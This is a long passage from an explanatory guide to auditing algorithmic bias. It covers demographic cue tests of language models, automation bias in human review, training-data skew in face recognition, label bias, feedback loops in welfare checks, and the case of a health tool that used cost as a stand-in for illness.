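Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the way an auditor signals a user's group affects the model's answers. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. The requests signaled the user's race or sex through a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation, and some signaled race through dialect. For each request, they measured how far the cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without it, then checked whether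 different cues for the same group moved answers in the same way.

Names from different lists had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of names and explicit labels agreed fairly well (0.84), but those of requests in African American Vernacular English matched the other hints much less (0.49). The form of the hint mattered more than the group it pointed to. "Black" and "White" versions of the same kind of hint moved the answers almost identically (0.98), while different hints at the same race did so much less (0.66). In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some hints made the answers more favourable to Black users and others less. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that disparities change with the hint, and that very explicit labels produce larger ones than subtle hints do. Any claim that a model is or isn't biased against Black users therefore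 needs to state how the auditor signalled race. It is better to use several kinds of signal and report the results for all of them.

The way an auditor asks for an answer can affect the result as much as an applicant's demographic group does. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered 2026 study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicants' names were changed. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while switching between rating applicants and ranking them produced effects similar in size to the demographic ones.

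The most serious limit of the test is that changing one attribute leaves its proxies in place. Without its gender column, the hiring model from the smile-detector story would pass a paired-input test on gender because gender would not be one of its inputs. That result would be true but badly misleading, since the model would still score women lower through the proxies.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words. Those accounts don't state the patient's race or income. If some groups describe their illness in ways the models handle worse, they will get worse advice, and a test that swaps "White" for "Black" in a tidy clinical summary can't detect this.

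An auditor can change several details at once, such as the name, the college and the employment gap. This is closer to how real applicants differ, but the auditor cannot tell which change caused a difference in the answers. It helps to run a narrower test first, changing only one attribute, and compare the result with each group's flag rate. If the answers differ in the narrower test, the system is responding to the attribute or to how the auditor signalled it. If the answers are the same but the groups' flag rates differ, the cause may be a proxy or a real difference between the groups.

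### After a person has decided

A recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. Many laws and company policies rely on this by requiring a human to review the system's advice, on the theory that the reviewer will catch its mistakes. To find out whether reviewers do, an auditor must compute the same rates for the final decisions as for the recommendations.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the theory in an experiment at the University of Washington. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened job candidates for 16 occupations, eight well-paid (such as nurse practitioner) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had already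 rated these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate plainly lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any round in which somebody chose him, so in every remaining round the participant had picked two men from one group and one from the other.

All participants did the first round without AI. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had made up. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group. Severely biased recommendations included everyone from one group and nobody from the other. To set the level of moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied how strongly those models preferred White candidates. They also tested an equally strong preference for the other group. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how likely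 participants were to pick more White than non-White candidates.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, away from them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
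| Severe, away from them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Human review was meant to remove the AI's bias but left nearly all of it in place. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants showed no significant preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and even then they followed the advice most of the time.

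Participants in the experiment probably deferred to the AI nearly as much as people ever will. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so following the AI saved effort without making the choice worse. Participants were online volunteers who had four minutes and no reason to fear a lawsuit. A recruiter who will have to work with the person she hires has more reason to read the résumés. Still, real recruiters often have to screen many similar applications in very little time.

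### When people follow advice and when they resist

Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny *automation bias*. In the hiring experiment, doubting the recommendations protected people only partly. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the chance of choosing mostly White candidates by 44.6 percentage points compared with no advice. People's reports of what influenced them were also a poor guide to what did. Those who said the recommendations hadn't been important to them shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias followed common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 points when it went against them.

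Professional experience may not help much either. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in recruitment helped the researchers predict who would follow the advice. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who said they distrusted AI still tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those participants were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the approach is promising but unproven. In their review of earlier work, Wilson and colleagues also report that people rely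 less blindly on AI when the task is easy, and that explanations help more when it is hard, though not always. Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether people reduce a system's bias or add to it.

Surveys give limited evidence of how people respond to biased recommendations in practice. *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* (Gupta, Parra and Dennehy, 2021) asked 387 people in the United States whether they would question a recommendation that seemed racist or sexist. Those with more collectivist values were more likely to say yes, as were those who scored higher on "masculinity" or disliked uncertainty. These answers show what people intend to do about a bias they have already noticed. In the hiring experiment, nobody told the participants that the advice was biased, and a real caseworker who sees one file at a time has little chance of spotting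 a pattern across hundreds.

### Even advice and uneven decisions

A disparity can also start with the people who use a system. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a judge who interprets a risk score in a way its designers never expected. The judge might grant bail to only one of two defendants with the same score.

Suppose the welfare agency now has better software. Each group again has 500 claimants, but now 100 in each warrant a check. In each group, the software flags 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 400, so all four rates match. Staff check every flagged claim from A, but they feel that many of the flags in B must be mistakes and dismiss half of them without any real basis. They therefore check 100 people in A and 50 in B. An honest claimant has a 5% chance of being checked in A and a 2.5% chance in B, while the agency catches 80% of the problem claims in A and 40% in B.

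An audit of the software would find nothing wrong, and neither would a manager who looked only at the share of checks that turned out to be justified. The false discovery rate is still 20% in both groups, because the staff dismissed correct and incorrect flags at the same rate within each group.

The agency can find the problem if it keeps a record of every recommendation next to the decision that followed. For each group,

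$$\text{share checked} = f \cdot a + (1-f) \cdot u$$

where $f$ is the flag rate, $a$ is the share of flagged claims that staff go on to check, and $u$ is the share of unflagged claims they check anyway. If $f$ is equal across groups and the share checked is not, the disparity began with $a$ or $u$, and retraining the software won't remove it. In the example $f$ is 20% in both groups, $u$ is zero, and $a$ is 100% for A and 50% for B.

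This case is invented, and there is little evidence of how often it happens. In the hiring experiment, neutral advice produced no significant preference, but the participants had shown none beforehand, and a workforce with firm opinions about group B might behave differently. A difference in $a$ also doesn't prove that the staff are prejudiced, because they may have information about a claim that the software lacks. The agency can find out by checking a random sample of the claims whose flags staff dismissed. In this example, 40 of the 50 dismissed claims would turn out to have warranted a check, the same proportion as among the flags staff acted on, so the staff had no better information than the software.

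## Testing the training data

If an agency finds a disparity in its software's recommendations before staff make any decisions, the training records are a natural place to look next. They can have two kinds of fault, each of which needs its own test. People may be missing from the records, as women were from the smile detector's pictures, or the records may describe people inaccurately, as the ratings did in the hiring model.

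### Why small groups get worse predictions

A sample can mirror the population exactly and still lead to worse predictions for a small group, as with the pregnant patients who made up 5% of both. Sampling noise is one reason. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan records, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and the true default rate $p$ is 10% in each. The typical error in a rate estimated from $n$ people is

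$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.0 percentage point for A and 4.2 points for B, so the bank could easily conclude that 6% or 14% of people in B default. B's standard error depends on how many people from B are in the records, and hardly at all on their share of the total. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, it would fall to 1.3 points.

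A small group also suffers when one formula has to serve everybody. Suppose the right answer is $a$ for people in A and $b$ for people in B, but the formula is so simple that it must give everyone the same answer $c$. Training then minimises

$$0.95\,(c-a)^2 + 0.05\,(c-b)^2$$

and the solution is $c = 0.95a + 0.05b$. The formula misses A's answer by 5% of the distance between $a$ and $b$, and B's by 95%. More records in the same proportions would change nothing. Equal numbers from each group would move $c$ to the midpoint, which helps B at A's expense. The proper repair is a formula that can treat the groups differently, so what looks like a shortage of data is partly a developer's choice.

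### How to test for missing people

The auditor first compares the training records with the people the system will serve, who may differ from the general population. The records and these people can differ greatly. For example, many developers have trained image software on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled pictures. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of these pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Software trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from Pakistan and India in several categories, such as "bridegroom". Training records can leave people out for ordinary reasons. A smartphone app reaches fewer old and poor people, and a hospital may hold test results only for patients whose doctors thought them ill enough to test.

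The images in a dataset can differ by group even when each group has the same number of people, so counting people is not enough to detect bias. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a dataset built to contain equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame.

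Next the auditor measures errors separately for each group, on test cases that the system has not seen and with enough people per group to detect a gap. Then she adds examples. She might retrain the system with 50, 100, 200 and 400 records from B, keeping the test cases the same, and plot the error for both groups each time:

- If B's error falls towards A's while A's stays put, B had too few records.
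- If B's error falls while A's rises, the formula is compromising between the groups and probably needs to be more flexible.
- If B's error levels off well above A's, more records of the same kind won't close the gap. The labels may be wrong, the features may say too little about people in B, or their cases may be harder.

A larger dataset can improve predictions for everyone, so she should also try adding the same number of records from A. If that helps B just as much, the whole dataset was too small. If nobody can collect more records from B, she can instead delete records from A until both groups have the same number. If A's error then rises to B's level, having too few records could by itself explain the gap.

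### Face recognition since 2018

Face recognition is the best-known example of software trained on too few people from some groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft, which made one of the programs, then balanced its data and quickly did much better on Black women. This is close to the test of adding examples, but Microsoft said at the time that it had also improved the classifier, so the new data may not account for all of the gain.

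Recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex, and its main official tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gives each company's algorithm pairs of photos of different people and counts the *false matches*, the pairs that the algorithm accepts as one person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST uses one threshold for everybody, set so that 3 in 100,000 pairs match falsely overall.

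The rates behind that average vary widely. For one algorithm in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the false match rate is about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists averaged NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best algorithms and found that false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Failures to recognise the same person in two photos varied much less.

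The gaps remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk given in June, showed that one algorithm's false match rate for young men ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where they were born. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported the same problem in the latest results.

Even 1 in 16,000 stops being small when police compare a face with a large database. If $n_j$ is the number of people from group $j$ in the database and $m_{ij}$ is the rate at which faces from groups $i$ and $j$ match falsely, then someone from group $i$ who is not in the database will match somebody there with a probability of roughly

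$$\sum_j n_j\, m_{ij}$$

NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and no one matches a person of the other sex. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man. Adding women to the database would raise their error rate further, but adding women to the training data would probably lower it. An auditor who reads that a group is "over-represented in the data" therefore has to find out whether the writer meant the database or the training data.

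### Are the training images to blame?

NIST attributes the gaps in false matches to companies not training their algorithms on diverse data and not training them to equalise false match rates. The lack of diverse data is training-data skew, while not equalising the rates is a developer choice. NIST can't separate the two causes with its tests because it never sees the companies' training data.

The best evidence that training data causes bias comes from comparing algorithms developed in different parts of the world. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. NIST has also found Chinese algorithms that make more false matches among Europeans. If some groups' faces were inherently harder to tell apart, algorithms from every region would do worse on the same groups.

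Balanced training data have not always produced equal results. The Federation of American Scientists reports experiments in which gaps between groups remained after balancing, and some in which less balanced data gave smaller gaps. It also tracked eight companies through successive versions of their algorithms. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age, while Sensetime's widened. Developers can evidently narrow these gaps, but they rarely disclose whether they did so with new data or a new design.

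The size of the gaps is also uncertain. NIST has relatively few photos of old West African women, so ratios involving them are noisy, and cameras and lighting may vary by country. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that, in practice, his company sees differences of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. His company has a stake in that figure, but ratios measured on visa photos may not hold elsewhere.

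*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports how the Cognitec algorithm, which British police use to search the Police National Database, performed on photos of 401 volunteers. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 police custody photos, split equally by sex and ethnic group, so an unbalanced database cannot explain the results.

| Ethnic group | False matches at threshold 0.8 | False matches at threshold 0.9 | Correct matches at threshold 0.9 |
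|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the algorithm then missed more Black people than White or Asian people. The training data were the same at both thresholds, so a data fault can cause serious false match problems at one threshold and none at another.

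*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) found that false alerts from an algorithm that scans live video differed significantly between groups at a threshold of 50 but not at 55. At 55, only three volunteers set off a false alert (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man), so almost no disparity could have been statistically significant.

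British police run about 25,000 searches of the national database a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The Home Office has bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that some users had uploaded photos that were blurred or showed several faces, which better training data would not fix.

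Bad records can distort these tests too. If a visa office files two photos of one woman under different names, an algorithm that correctly matches them is scored as making a false match. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such filing mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others, which would make people from those countries seem harder to recognise.

### Past decisions as labels

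Historical bias is hard to spot because the records can be accurate. A record that a company rejected a woman in 2012 may be correct, but it becomes misleading when software treats the rejection as evidence that she was unsuitable.

The usual example is the software Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants, which was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made it ignore those terms but couldn't rule out bias through other terms, and abandoned the project. The public account doesn't establish whether the cause was too few women in the records, past decisions that favoured men, or both.

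To test for biased decisions, an auditor needs an outcome that the original decision-makers did not control. For the hiring model, she could give past candidates a work task and have it marked on the same scale as the ratings, by people who don't know who did it. Write $\bar{Y}'$ for a group's average rating and $\bar{Z}$ for its average mark on the task. The points that the raters took off women are then approximately

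$$b \approx (\bar{Z}_{\text{women}} - \bar{Y}'_{\text{women}}) - (\bar{Z}_{\text{men}} - \bar{Y}'_{\text{men}})$$

If women averaged 6.0 in the ratings and 6.8 on the task, and men averaged 6.7 and 6.9, then $b$ is 0.6 points. The test has to include rejected candidates. The outcome also has to be measured independently of the ratings, because performance reviews written by the same managers could contain the same penalty.

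Sometimes the records are accurate but people disagree about what the system should do with them, and no test of the data can settle that disagreement. Suresh and Guttag note that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and ask whether 5% of the pictures in an image search for "CEO" should show women. Google chose to show a higher share of women.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

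Labels can also be wrong, and errors may be more common in one group. To test for this directly, an auditor draws a random sample from each group, has at least two experts relabel every case without seeing the old labels, and counts the corrections by group and direction. For example, experts might re-examine 200 files from each of two groups. In group A they reverse 20 labels, ten in each direction. In group B they reverse 40, of which 35 change from "unsuitable" to "suitable". The errors in A roughly cancel out, but those in B would teach a system to reject suitable candidates. If the experts disagree with each other more often about B, their new labels for that group are also less reliable.

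Relabelling won't detect a badly chosen target, because the labels may all be correct. For example, a hospital that uses cost to stand in for illness may have recorded every cost accurately.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used two sets of labels to study software that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans to help doctors plan treatment. Such software tends to do worse on younger patients, and researchers often attribute this to their denser breast tissue. The dataset covers 1,506 patients, each with one outline by an expert and one by an earlier automated system. Patients aged 40 or under had a high-quality automated outline only about 70% as often as patients aged 55 or over.

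Parikh and colleagues trained new models on 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

Here $P$ is the region the model marked and $R$ is the region in the reference. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The table shows the average scores for the youngest and oldest groups.

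| How they trained the model | Reference outlines | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On experts' outlines | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| The same model | Machine's | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Machine's outlines swapped in for some younger patients | Experts' | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Machine's outlines swapped in for some older patients | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
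| Equal numbers of hard cases at each age | Experts' | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| On machine's outlines throughout | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The model in the top row was trained on equal numbers from each age group, so unequal numbers cannot explain its gap of 0.040. The same model's gap appeared to be 0.056, or 40% larger, when judged against the machine's outlines. The model had not changed, so the extra 0.016 came from the reference standard. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. The reference standard exaggerated the gap here, but it could also hide one if it made the same mistakes as the model.

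In the swap experiments, Parikh and colleagues replaced the experts' outlines with the machine's for one age group at a time. They conclude that the gap stayed stable and that sensitivity to label quality doesn't cause it. The evidence for this is weak. They replaced only outlines where the machine already agreed closely with the experts, so the models were trained on nearly the same labels as before. The gap also grew to 0.057 in the swap for older patients, because older patients' scores went up. The experiments show that small changes to good labels didn't lower younger patients' scores, but they don't show whether bad labels did.

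Giving each age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036, so the gap isn't mainly caused by younger patients having more hard cases. Parikh and colleagues infer that younger patients' hard cases are different in kind. This is consistent with their tumours being 66% larger on average and more varied in size. But the experiment didn't rule out that some cases counted as "hard" were much harder than others. Parikh and colleagues also cite a plot of the model's internal representations, but it shows the age groups largely overlapping, and it's difficult to see how that supports their argument.

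Training entirely on the machine's outlines widened the gap between age groups to 0.066, measured this time against the experts' outlines. Younger patients' scores fell by 0.051, about twice the 0.025 drop for older patients. This is the study's clearest result about cause, because the drops came from errors the model had learned from the machine's outlines. It matters for any team that saves money by using one model to label the next model's training data.

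The original gap of 0.040 remains unexplained. Parikh and colleagues treat the experts' outlines as the truth, but experts may also find tumours harder to trace in dense tissue. A second set of experts could test this by outlining a sample of the same scans, to see whether the two sets disagree more about younger patients. The original gap is also uncertain, with a 95% margin of about ±0.03 based on the reported spread of scores. Comparisons between experiments should be more precise because they use many of the same patients, but the paper doesn't give margins for them.

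### Outcomes that nobody checked

Many records lack an outcome for some people because of an earlier decision. A lender can observe repayment only for the loans it granted, and a welfare agency learns whether a claim was in order only if somebody checks it. Amsterdam's welfare-screening model was trained on past investigations.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, and 10% of claims in each group have a problem. Staff check 300 randomly chosen claims in A and 100 in B, and find 30 problems in A and 10 in B. If the agency's files list every unchecked claim as "no problem", the recorded rates are 3% for A and 1% for B, and software trained on them will treat A as three times as risky.

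Dropping the unchecked claims gives the right answer, 10% for each group, but only because staff chose at random which claims to check. If they instead checked people in B only on strong suspicion and found 30 problems in 100 checks, the checked claims would make B look three times as risky as A. Selective checking can make a group look more or less risky than it is, and nobody can tell which from the files alone.

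The agency can test the data by checking some claims at random, whatever their score, and keeping those results separate. With 1,000 random checks in each group, it would know each group's true rate to within about two percentage points. The drawback is that about 900 of every 1,000 checks would fall on people whose claims are in order. Similarly, a bank can lend small amounts to a random few of the applicants it would normally reject.

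A court can't release defendants at random to see who reoffends. But if it assigns cases to judges by rota, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. The extra defendants lenient judges release then give some idea of how the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. This doesn't help with defendants every judge would detain.

### Feedback loops

Selective checking gets worse when software selects whom to check and is then trained on the results. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 checks a year, and 10% of claims in each of two groups, A and B, have a problem. In the past, staff happened to check A more. The agency now divides its checks in proportion to the square of the number of problems found in each group the year before. This rule is a simple stand-in for software that concentrates on the highest scores.

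| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Problems found in A | Problems found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 2 | 835 | 165 | 84 | 16 |
| 3 | 962 | 38 | 96 | 4 |
| 4 | 998 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

After four years the agency has almost stopped checking B, and its records seem to justify that, although the groups never differed. A rule that used the numbers themselves instead of their squares would keep the split at 600 and 400 forever, so it would never correct the skew.

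The number of problems found divided by the number of checks is about 10% for both groups in every year with enough checks to estimate the rate. An agency can therefore detect this loop easily if it records every check, not just the problems found. In practice, staff or software usually also choose whom to check within each group, so the rates can differ even when the groups are alike.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis that classifies feedback loops, cites PredPol, a US program that predicted where crimes would occur. A 2021 investigation found that the program disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could unequal records from before the program. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where police patrol, such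 as a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims.

The welfare agency's best safeguard is to choose some checks at random every year and compare the trend there with the trend in the rest of its records. If B looks steadily safer in the rest of the records but not in the random checks, the system is creating the difference. The random sample has to be large enough to show this. With 50 random checks a year in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their rates would be about 12 percentage points, so the agency would have to pool several years of results or set aside many more checks.

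## Testing the developers' choices

Developers choose a target, the features, a way of handling small groups, a type of model and a threshold. Any of these choices can produce a disparity even when the records stay the same, so an auditor tests them one at a time. She changes one choice, rebuilds the system from the same training records and measures the disparity again on the same test cases. Training often involves some randomness, so she first rebuilds the original system several times to see how much the disparity varies when no choice has changed. A later difference must exceed that variation before she can attribute it to a choice.

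### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case of a bad target is a commercial tool that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the tool's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, and cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

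The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's costs the following year. Race was not an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of closer care. The tool referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

Cost is a reasonable thing to predict because sick people cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But a patient's costs also depend on how much care she gets. The study's central finding, reproduced in Autor's (2025) lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, is that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poorer patients may lack transport or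 time off work, Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently.

Suppose each chronic illness adds $k$ to a patient's expected cost, and Black patients cost $d$ less at any level of illness. A Black and a White patient with the same predicted cost then differ in illness by

$$H_{\text{Black}} - H_{\text{White}} = \frac{d}{k}$$

If $k$ were $3,600, a $d$ of $1,801 would mean that the Black patient had an average of half an illness more. Predicting cost perfectly would not remove this difference.

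Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault through three comparisons:

1. They compared illness at equal scores. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions, and their test results were worse too, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The test results matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.
2. They compared cost at equal scores and found almost no difference. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An audit that checked the tool against its own target would have passed it.
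3. They compared cost at equal illness, which produced the $1,801.

The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the relationship between cost and illness differed between them. The disparity therefore came from the developers' choice of cost as the target.

The study's most quoted figure is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got this figure from a simulation, not from a retrained tool. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure shows how far the original selection was from one based on illness.

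### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, without race, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The largest loss was in predicting cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the weakest alternative. A hospital that cares about illness therefore gives up fairly little accuracy on cost by predicting illness instead.

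The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. According to Autor, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but changed the target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the target changed, this is unusually direct evidence that it caused most of the disparity. The maker and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the tool.

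The company, Optum, still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all a doctor's judgement. This objection is fair for patients whom the tool referred to their doctors, but weaker for the top 3%, who qualified automatically. Government Technology reported that in October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it.

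Later work has shown that the test can be run with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3% of the total, with equal numbers from each race. That sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets, so a team could run such a check before building anything.

Many systems still predict spending. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* describes how the US government sets payments to private Medicare insurers using a formula that predicts each member's spending from demographics and diagnoses. Spending is a more natural target for setting payments than for choosing who needs care, but if a group has received too little treatment in the past, the formula will tend to pay insurers too little to treat that group properly.

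### Why deleting race or sex may not help

Leaving race out of the cost tool did not protect Black patients. A simple version of the hiring model from the smile-detector story shows why. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are equally suitable, but raters gave every man a 7 and every woman a 6. The developer deletes the sex column but keeps the one for career gaps.

| | Women | Men | Average rating, which becomes the score |
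|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 60 | 10 | 6.14 |
| No career gap | 40 | 90 | 6.69 |

Women now score 6.36 on average and men 6.64, so the difference has shrunk from 1 point to 0.27. But if the company interviews everyone who scores above 6.5, it will interview 90% of the men and 40% of the women. The ten men with career gaps also get lower scores, because the model scores them like women with similar records. With more proxies, the remaining columns identify sex more accurately and the difference rises back towards a full point.

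Proxies can be hard to spot by reading a list of inputs. *Bias in vital signs?* found that models can predict patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. An auditor can check for proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the features that remain after the group column is deleted. If it succeeds, the information is still available to the software, even though staff no longer see it.

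Removing race from a model can increase a racial disparity. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) built two models of bowel cancer risk for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, one with race and one without. Family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but had no measurable effect among Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less reliably recorded. The model without race adjusted for family history in the same way for everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under this model and 74.4% under the model with race. The two models ranked patients almost equally well, so a developer who compared only their overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either.

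In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the health-cost data to test a model without demographics or past costs as inputs. They kept future cost as the target. The smaller model identified more patients with serious health needs, and more Black patients, than the full model at every programme size they tried.

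The two results fit together once the target is taken into account. Zink and colleagues predicted cancer itself, so race helped correct a badly recorded input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues predicted a proxy, and the extra inputs mostly helped the model predict the part of cost that had nothing to do with illness. They give a rule for such cases. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $Z$ the feature in doubt and $X$ the other features. If the prediction is linear in $Z$, dropping $Z$ improves predictions of the true outcome when

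$$\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested again. But police there make an arrest for a larger share of offences, so that person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record and may be less likely to offend again. If so, including the district in a model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. Developers cannot check for this without data on actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate it, and they suggest collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample where possible.

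### Small groups

When a group has few records, developers can keep it as it is, merge it with other groups, leave it out, or give its records more weight. The last option, which Amsterdam tried on its welfare-screening model, can do much the same as collecting more data. In the earlier example of one formula for two groups, B supplied 5% of the records and the formula settled on $c = 0.95a + 0.05b$. If each record from B counts $w$ times, the answer becomes

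$$c = \frac{0.95a + 0.05wb}{0.95 + 0.05w}$$

With $w = 19$, it lies halfway between the groups, just as it would with equal numbers of records.

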